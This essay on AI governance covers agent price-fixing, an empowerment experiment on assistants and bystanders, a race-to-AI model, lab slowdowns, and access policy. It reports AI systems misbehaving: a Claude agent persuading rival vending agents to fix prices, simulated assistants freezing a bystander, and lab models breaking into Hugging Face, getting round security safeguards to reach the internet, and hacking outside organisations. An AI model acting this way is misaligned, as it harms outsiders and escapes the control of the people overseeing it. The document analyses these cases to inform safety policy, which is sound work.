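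In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported a more open case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine in competition with other models, under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude persuaded its competitors to agree on prices. Such a strong instruction encourages ruthless behaviour, but a shopkeeper might well give her agent a similar one.

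Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

These experiments mostly used models that companies have since replaced, and they can't show how agents would behave under good laws. But they are evidence against the hope that more capable agents will cooperate for everyone's benefit. Krier's Coasean bargaining would make agreements easier to reach, but some of them would harm people who weren't part of them.

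### Help for one person that limits another

An agent can also harm outsiders without making any agreement. To measure such harm, researchers use a definition of empowerment from information theory, which is how much a person's actions determine what state they end up in. Empowerment is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the person's actions A. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

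Suppose a woman in a corridor chooses one of four doors at random, and each leads to a different room. Her choice determines where she ends up, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a neighbour's robot blocks two of the doors, choosing either of those leaves her in the corridor, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the robot instead ignores her choice and carries her to a random room, she can still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore distinguishes being able to bring about good things from having them happen to her, though it doesn't measure whether she likes the rooms.

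Yang and colleagues used this measure in simulations of assistants and bystanders. In each five-by-five grid, the user and the bystander walked towards goals that moved once reached, with boxes and walls in the way. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under an assistant that acted at random.

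Some assistants could only push boxes next to them, while the most powerful could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Among the most powerful, assistants that pursued the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for those that tried to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it, while the others already allowed for her moving around. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or left her trapped in a corner because freeing her would not have helped its user.

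The paper counts any reduction, however small, as disempowerment, so an assistant with no systematic effect might appear to disempower the bystander in many layouts by chance, and several of the other rates were between 43 and 61 per cent. The gap between 27 and 96 per cent is much better evidence, because it shows that an equally powerful assistant with a different objective can disempower the bystander in far fewer layouts.

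The researchers also tested an assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts in which the self-interested version had harmed the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Customers might not choose such an assistant, which is a reason for common rules. The experiment doesn't test Zuckerberg's claim that people are safer when everyone has an agent, because the bystander had no assistant and never changed her behaviour in response. Her own agent might free her from the corner, or the two agents might compete for the same box.

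### A model of a race to build AI

The insurers' game also leaves out who is ahead and how much the rivals dislike each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both in a model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

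The winning team's AI works with probability s, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1 (capability minus safety). It loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

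If none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But it also adds the same tiny amount of risk to the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, se/µ, equals the loss, 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. More teams and more hostility both lower safety, while a higher µ raises it because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

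Armstrong and colleagues also model the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when µ is 1.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
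| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has to take large risks to have any chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the best team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

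Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't estimate the danger of any real race. The finding about information is a poor argument against inspecting AI companies, because the teams in the model can't make agreements and so can only use information to race. In reality, companies that have agreed to take precautions need to know whether the others are complying. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements for dangerous races and warn that secrecy can damage trust.

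### How far AI companies have slowed down

People at leading AI companies have described their own race in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training in July 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that became necessary. Like the insurers, they were asking for a rule that would also bind their rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

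In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it was as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident. He noted that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products because such agreements usually hurt customers, and this can also hinder agreements made for safety.

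On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to gain internet access.

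The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay had postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and considers it slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continued.

Amodei also said Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones, and he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The delays would add up because they apply to each new model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, capping the share of computing power that companies can use to make AI more capable.

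| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

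The estimates have wide margins of error and refer to different milestones. For example, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delay is limited because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

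Amodei and the forecasters could both be right about the six weeks. He was describing what Anthropic gave up against its rivals, and they were estimating how much time the world gained. One would expect a company that slows down alone to give up a lot for a small public benefit. But the forecast leaves out a benefit Amodei was aiming for. If Anthropic used the time to protect the model from thieves, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days.

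The race model fits Anthropic's behaviour better than the insurers' game because it allows a leader to give up part of its lead for safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A shared slowdown would also help the leader stay ahead. The public therefore has a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, although Anthropic's rules might still be good.

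Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practices afterwards, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The equivalent in the insurers' game would be customers preferring the company with human checks.

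Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. This seems right. Rivals can also copy a safety practice much more easily than a delay, because they can adopt a safety test and still release their models on time.

A shared limit would need a measure that companies can't easily cheat. Pachocki has proposed one based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but points out that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse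 than it otherwise could, so it might stay within the limit.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about China. He thinks developers need many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead, so any adequate slowdown must include China. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei's position combines a short lead with high hostility, the conditions under which the race model predicts the least caution.

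### Whether two rivals would race less than billions of users

Most people with their own AI agents would not be in the race to build more powerful AI. If five companies supply everybody's agents, there are five racers, the same number as if those companies used their AI to run the economy themselves. This weakens an argument that supporters of central direction can make, that a race between two large powers would be easier to stop than one between billions of people. Wide use could still add racers if people build new models from open weights, and it gives developers more customers to compete for.

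Billions of users would still have coordination problems. Each user's agent might reserve tables at three restaurants and cancel two, or the agents might together overload a hospital's appointment system. Governments can often manage these problems, for example by charging for cancellations, just as they set quotas to limit fishing. (A single user who can cause enormous harm is a different problem.) But two rival states have no government above them, so nobody can impose a rule on both.

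Voluntary agreements are easier with fewer competitors. Suppose the two insurers agree to keep human checks, and if one drops them, the other will follow a year later. An insurer that cheats gains $11 million in the first year, then loses $10 million every year after that, so its losses exceed its gain early in the third year. With ten equal insurers and the same assumptions about customers, a cheating insurer gains $35.8 million in the first year and then loses only $2 million a year, so the losses would take about 18 years to outweigh the gain.

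This advantage depends on seeing what the rival does and having future years to respond. A company or state that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead may not worry about later retaliation.

Two rivals may also be more hostile to each other than several would be. In the race model, if nobody knows how capable anyone is, two enemies (e = 1) have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five mildly hostile teams (e = 0.2) have none. If all capabilities are public, the chance is 67 per cent for the two enemies and 39 per cent for the five teams. Merging all of a country's developers could therefore make the world more dangerous if it turned a commercial race into a contest between two states.

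The Cold War gives some support to both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on limits to some of their missiles in 1972. Yet by 1986 they had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them.

Critch describes how two countries could destroy each other with AI even though neither wanted a war. Each country has a system that monitors for attacks, and one system reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically. In another, people decide, but they have publicly promised to retaliate, and the faulty system is their only source of information. Human review would prevent this war only if the people had another way to check the report and enough time to use it.

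## Can wide access to powerful AI be kept safe?

Rules and quotas can manage billions of users who each cause a little trouble, but they protect less well against a single user who can cause a disaster. Whether wide access to powerful AI can be safe therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is very different for computer viruses and biological ones.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

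*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

His main example is an imaginary history in which a student could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists might keep the simple method secret for a while, but others would soon rediscover it, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Even the very few people who want to destroy a city would be enough to destroy many.

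Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, and they have no reliable way to solve problems that require them to work together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

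A weapon that is harder to make can still threaten civilisation if it does more damage. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five moderately skilled people a year to make. If it is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

The general remedy Bostrom describes is policing that stops almost every such attempt in advance. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every state would have to take part, because an attacker could work from any that refused.

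Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a despot crush a rebellion or let an intolerant majority punish unusual ways of life, and he gives no overall verdict on whether to build it. But he points out that building it would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. So governments might have to install it before anybody knew whether they needed it. This is the hardest part of his argument to accept, because people would face a lasting risk of tyranny in return for protection against an invention that might never come.

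### Small chances across eight billion people

Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of attempting something that would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. If people act independently, the chance that nobody makes an attempt in a given year is (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance and N is the number of people. That is about 0.03 per cent, so the chance of at least one attempt is 99.97 per cent, and the expected number of attempts is about eight a year.

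Reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe does little to reduce the risk. If better mental health care halved p, the chance of at least one attempt would still be 98 per cent. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the number of such people might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Stopping attempts works much better, but defences have to be extremely good. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

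| Share of attempts that defences stop | In one year, if people act independently | Over 50 years, if people act independently | In one year, if attempts come in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 98% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | 4% | 0.08% |

In the last column, attempts are no longer independent. One famous attack might inspire hundreds of imitators, or somebody might publish a way round the safeguards of a popular AI model. Here, 800 people make an attempt in one year out of every hundred and nobody does in the other 99, so the average is still eight attempts a year. Defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts are now almost useless, because about eight of the 800 would still get through in the bad year.

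Clustering also makes a record without catastrophes weaker evidence of safety, because this world would have a 61 per cent chance of going 50 years without one even if it had no defences. A similar problem arises if billions of people's agents run on the same model, since one fault could make many of them misbehave at once.

All of this depends on an invented value for p. If p were one in a trillion, the yearly risk would be only 0.8 per cent, even with no defences. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people, would want to cause mass destruction and would not fear punishment. For p to be one in a billion, one in a thousand of these people would have to be able to try in any given year. Nobody knows how far powerful AI would raise that fraction, because an attacker may also need materials, money, helpers and patience.

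### The centre's own chance of causing a disaster

A government that allowed only 100,000 people to use the strongest AI would reduce the yearly risk from users to about 0.01 per cent, if p stayed at one in a billion. But the people who control the AI can cause a catastrophe too. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who opposes "plan C", answers Bostrom's surveillance scenario by arguing that the centre is often a source of risk. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, although scientists still dispute this, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

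Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models hacked the Australian government in 2026, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published the essay. In September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations at the time, so keeping them from the public would not have prevented these intrusions.

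These incidents don't by themselves favour wide access, because the same companies would still build and test models if everyone could use them. The comparison between wide and exclusive access depends on whether exclusive control makes these companies more dangerous. Suppose they have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year when many other people have strong AI, and a 2 per cent chance when nobody else does, because outsiders are then less able to check or resist them.

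With p at one in a billion and users acting independently, the total risk from wide access is about 8 per cent a year if defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, and 1.3 per cent if they stop 99.9 per cent. The risk from restricted access is about 2 per cent, so wide access is safer only if defences stop more than about 99.8 per cent of attempts. If exclusive control made developers no more dangerous, restricted access would always be safer in this calculation.

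The calculation counts every catastrophe equally. Someone who thinks people could recover from a severe epidemic but not from a permanent dictatorship would give more weight to the risk from central control, and could reasonably accept weaker defences in return for wider access.

### Helping defenders first

Buterin first set out his alternative in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who had argued for faster technological progress. Buterin also wanted progress, but mainly in technologies that protect people more than they threaten them and don't give central authorities more power. He called this "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

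Buterin's emphasis on defence supports his emphasis on decentralisation, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. If attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence.

Bostrom had proposed a similar approach, differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He warned that this can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over protection at every level of technology. Critics in AI safety also told Buterin that defenders might have too little time, because superintelligence could arrive within about six years.

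Buterin responded with two temporary measures. The milder is legal liability, mainly for people who use an AI but also for companies that build it or offer it as a service. He would consider extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. That would give a hospital, for example, a strong reason to keep its computers up to date, but it would also make the hospital pay for an attack in which it was a victim. Liability also can't deter somebody who expects to die, or compensate people for a disaster that costs more than anyone owns.

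If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all renewed their permission each week. The bodies could only permit all the chips or none, so they couldn't punish one country or company. This cleverly limits their power, but any one of them could still halt most of the world's AI, which makes the plan less decentralised than his other proposals. Buterin says this would only gain time, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

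Naam makes a related argument for wide access. Every hospital, water company and small online shop has its own computers to protect, and he says democratising AI is the best way to give their defenders the tools they need. He thinks the controls proposed to prevent misuse of open models could lead to totalitarianism.

### Software flaws and the shortage of people to fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a compromise between restricted and wide access, called Project Glasswing. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding security flaws for a general release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

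The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. By October the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

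Fixing them has been much slower, at least in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the security company VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public figures. As of early November, Anthropic had individually listed 7,349 of 37,966 possible flaws and marked 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had no recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 new fixes since September. At that rate, fixing the flaws already reported would take more than 50 years.

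That projection is too pessimistic about software as a whole. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public list covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also said in May that it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. Some of the reports also don't need a fix, though checking them still takes up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor flaws.

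Attackers have exploited very few of these flaws so far. By November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks that used only two. This could mean defenders found the others in time, or that most would never have interested an attacker. Attackers could exploit more of them once they have models as capable as Mythos.

Giving defenders early access to a model helps less when they are slow to fix the flaws they find with it. Suppose attackers with the same model have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a particular flaw. Developers take 14 days to write a fix, and users take another 30 to install it. If both sides get the model at the same time, attackers have a 36 per cent chance of finding the flaw before users are safe. A 30-day head start for defenders reduces this to 13 per cent. But if an overworked maintainer doesn't look at the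 report for 90 days, the head start only reduces the attackers' chance from 74 to 65 per cent.

Naam is right that many defenders need good tools, but some need help more. Companies used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects often have nobody to share the work with, and some asked Anthropic to send its bug reports more slowly. Buterin has long argued for new ways to fund widely used but little-noticed open-source projects. Paying maintainers would probably help many of them more than sending more reports would.

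Anthropic has since created three levels of access for vetted security workers. In a test of 50 cyberattack tasks, its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for people with the basic defensive level. At the next level, for people authorised to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the tasks. These results suggest that a company can give defenders more help without giving everyone the same abilities. But someone who passes the vetting under a false identity also gets those abilities, and defenders the company rejects may have no way to appeal.

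The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a public relations success and criticised the company for withholding details. If he is right, keeping Mythos from the public gives defenders little advantage, because attackers can use similar models. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos did have an advantage at first, as do tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which it was the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon.

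### Why defence against disease takes longer

A company can send a software fix around the world within hours, although users may be slow to install it, and damaged systems can often be restored from backups. People's bodies can't be restored that way, and vaccines take much longer than software fixes. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until Britain did in December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them.

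Buterin would therefore rely mainly on defences that work against many diseases and are in place before an outbreak. He describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two earlier pandemics, pocket devices can detect the virus in the air, and most buildings have good filters. Sixty per cent of people wear masks when the virus is present and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

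Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, so one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Air filters halve the number each person infects to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take the other precautions, and this prevents 60 per cent of the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks, even if nobody knows who started it. But if each person would normally infect six others, the same measures leave an average of 1.92, and the number of new cases nearly doubles with every round. These defences would give people more time to develop a vaccine, but would not replace it.

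Biological attacks are easier to prevent than software attacks in one way, because the attacker needs physical materials and equipment. Bostrom suggests background checks for people who work in some laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that fewer people own the machines that make it. These controls would be much less intrusive than freedom tags and would leave ordinary people free to use AI for nearly everything else. However, they only work against weapons whose ingredients are scarce enough to control.

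Wide access is easier to justify for software than for biology. An AI model that finds flaws in a program also helps the program's developers fix them, and the developers can release the fixes quickly. Detailed help with dangerous biology could benefit an attacker long before it led to a vaccine. AI companies can reasonably let most people use a model for coding while allowing only vetted researchers to use its most dangerous biological abilities.

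### Models that nobody can recall

A company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and withdraw a dangerous model only if it runs the model itself. If it publishes the weights, a user can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company can't take back the copies.

Open weights also help defenders. A bank can check its private code with an open model on its own computers, without sending the code to an AI company, and no provider can cut the bank off during an attack. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open AI is important for protection when AI can hack voting systems and benefits infrastructure. Lane also wants open AI to come from many developers, not mainly from Meta.

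For models that can find software flaws, a delay between restricted and open release could provide some of the benefits of both, if people use the time to fix the flaws the model finds. A delay would help less in biology, where defenders may need years to improve buildings and vaccine production. Developers should therefore test for dangerous biological abilities before they publish a model's weights, which they can't recall afterward, and keep the weights private if the model would substantially help an attacker.

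### Altman's trade of harm for agency

Altman accepts more risk than many of his critics do. In an interview with Politico in October 2026, he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. He would not severely restrict access to prevent every hack and scam, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it. Malmén (2026) reports in *Altman* that Altman also repeated his objection to leaving the technology with a single laboratory.

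Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones. Most societies make similar trade-offs, such as letting people drive even though some drivers will kill others. But a tiny chance that any one user causes a catastrophe can add up to a large chance across all users, so a company can't tell whether a risk is bounded if it looks at only one user at a time.

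Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make this choice. She cited a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and another in which 63 per cent favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. These figures are good evidence that Americans want more regulation. But someone can want independent standards and still accept a few more scams in return for a useful agent, so the polls don't establish Austin's view that most people reject Altman's trade altogether.

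Her objection about authority is stronger, and it also applies to restricted access. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide which hospitals and banks could use Mythos first. A decision may also harm different people from those it benefits. A pensioner who has never used an agent may lose her savings to an AI-assisted fraud, while a small company that can't get a restricted model may suffer an attack that the model would have helped it prevent.

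Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to require tests and to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The regulator could make these tradeoffs with more authority than a company has, if elected representatives set its limits on risk and could change them. It could reverse the release of a model that a company hosts, but once a company had published a model's weights, it could do little about the copies.

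## Would power stay dispersed, and could a central holder be held to account?

A regulator can reverse a company's decisions only while the company is weaker than the state behind the regulator. Individually steered AI and central automation both depend on a lasting balance of power like this one. If people have their own agents, they need several suppliers of roughly equal strength to stay in business. Under central automation, they need some way to restrain or remove whoever runs it.

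### Who owns the computers

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A developer then needs many more chips to run the model for its customers.

Most of those chips belong to a handful of companies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter. In a 2025 study of large computing clusters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent, leaving universities and governments far behind. About three-quarters of the computing power in the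 study was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although the study covered only a fraction of the world's clusters.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, partly from companies that sell competing models. Either the developer or its cloud provider could therefore cut off a personal agent. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could stop new entrants from buying any.

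People who run open-weight models on their own machines don't depend on a provider, but they have to accept a weaker model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, wrote in August that Chinese open-weight models had matched the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at a much lower price. Epoch's comparison is better evidence because it uses test scores, but it covers only cybersecurity, and open models may match closed ones on other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

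Open models also depend on companies that pay for training and then give away the result. Wheatley notes that OpenAI has published two such models, both much weaker than its best, and Anthropic has published none. If the companies that publish weights stopped, people would keep their copies, but those copies would soon be out of date.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Computing power would give its owners a bigger advantage if they could use it to make AI improve itself. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, looked for evidence of such self-improvement at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

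The main evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's version of an Epoch index that combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

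The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve on than ordinary work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If so, Anthropic knows things about speeding up research that its rivals don't, which could turn a small lead into a large one.

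Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work in October, when the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

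Sina's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that by the end of November, DeepMind's new head was instead crediting Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, so he had good reason to make the comeback sound impressive. The measured result in the October report deserves more weight than his interview remark, but the report could have missed a change that was just beginning.

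Anthropic's released models have not pulled well ahead, as they should have if Anthropic alone had been improving twice as fast for a year. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index, and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February. Perhaps the other companies have sped up too, Anthropic's true rate is near the low end of METR's range, or its strongest models are still unreleased. Google's recovery is good news for dispersal because a developer that fell behind was able to catch up. However, Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, so a small company might not be able to do the same.

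### How a short lead can grow

An open model that is six months behind today may fall further behind. Suppose the leading companies progress at twice the old pace while open-weight developers continue at the old pace. In a year, the leaders would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the open developers 12, so the gap would grow from 6 months' worth to 18. Open developers could keep the delay at six calendar months by learning from the leaders' models. Even then, the gap in ability would double, because the leaders would achieve twice as much in those six months.

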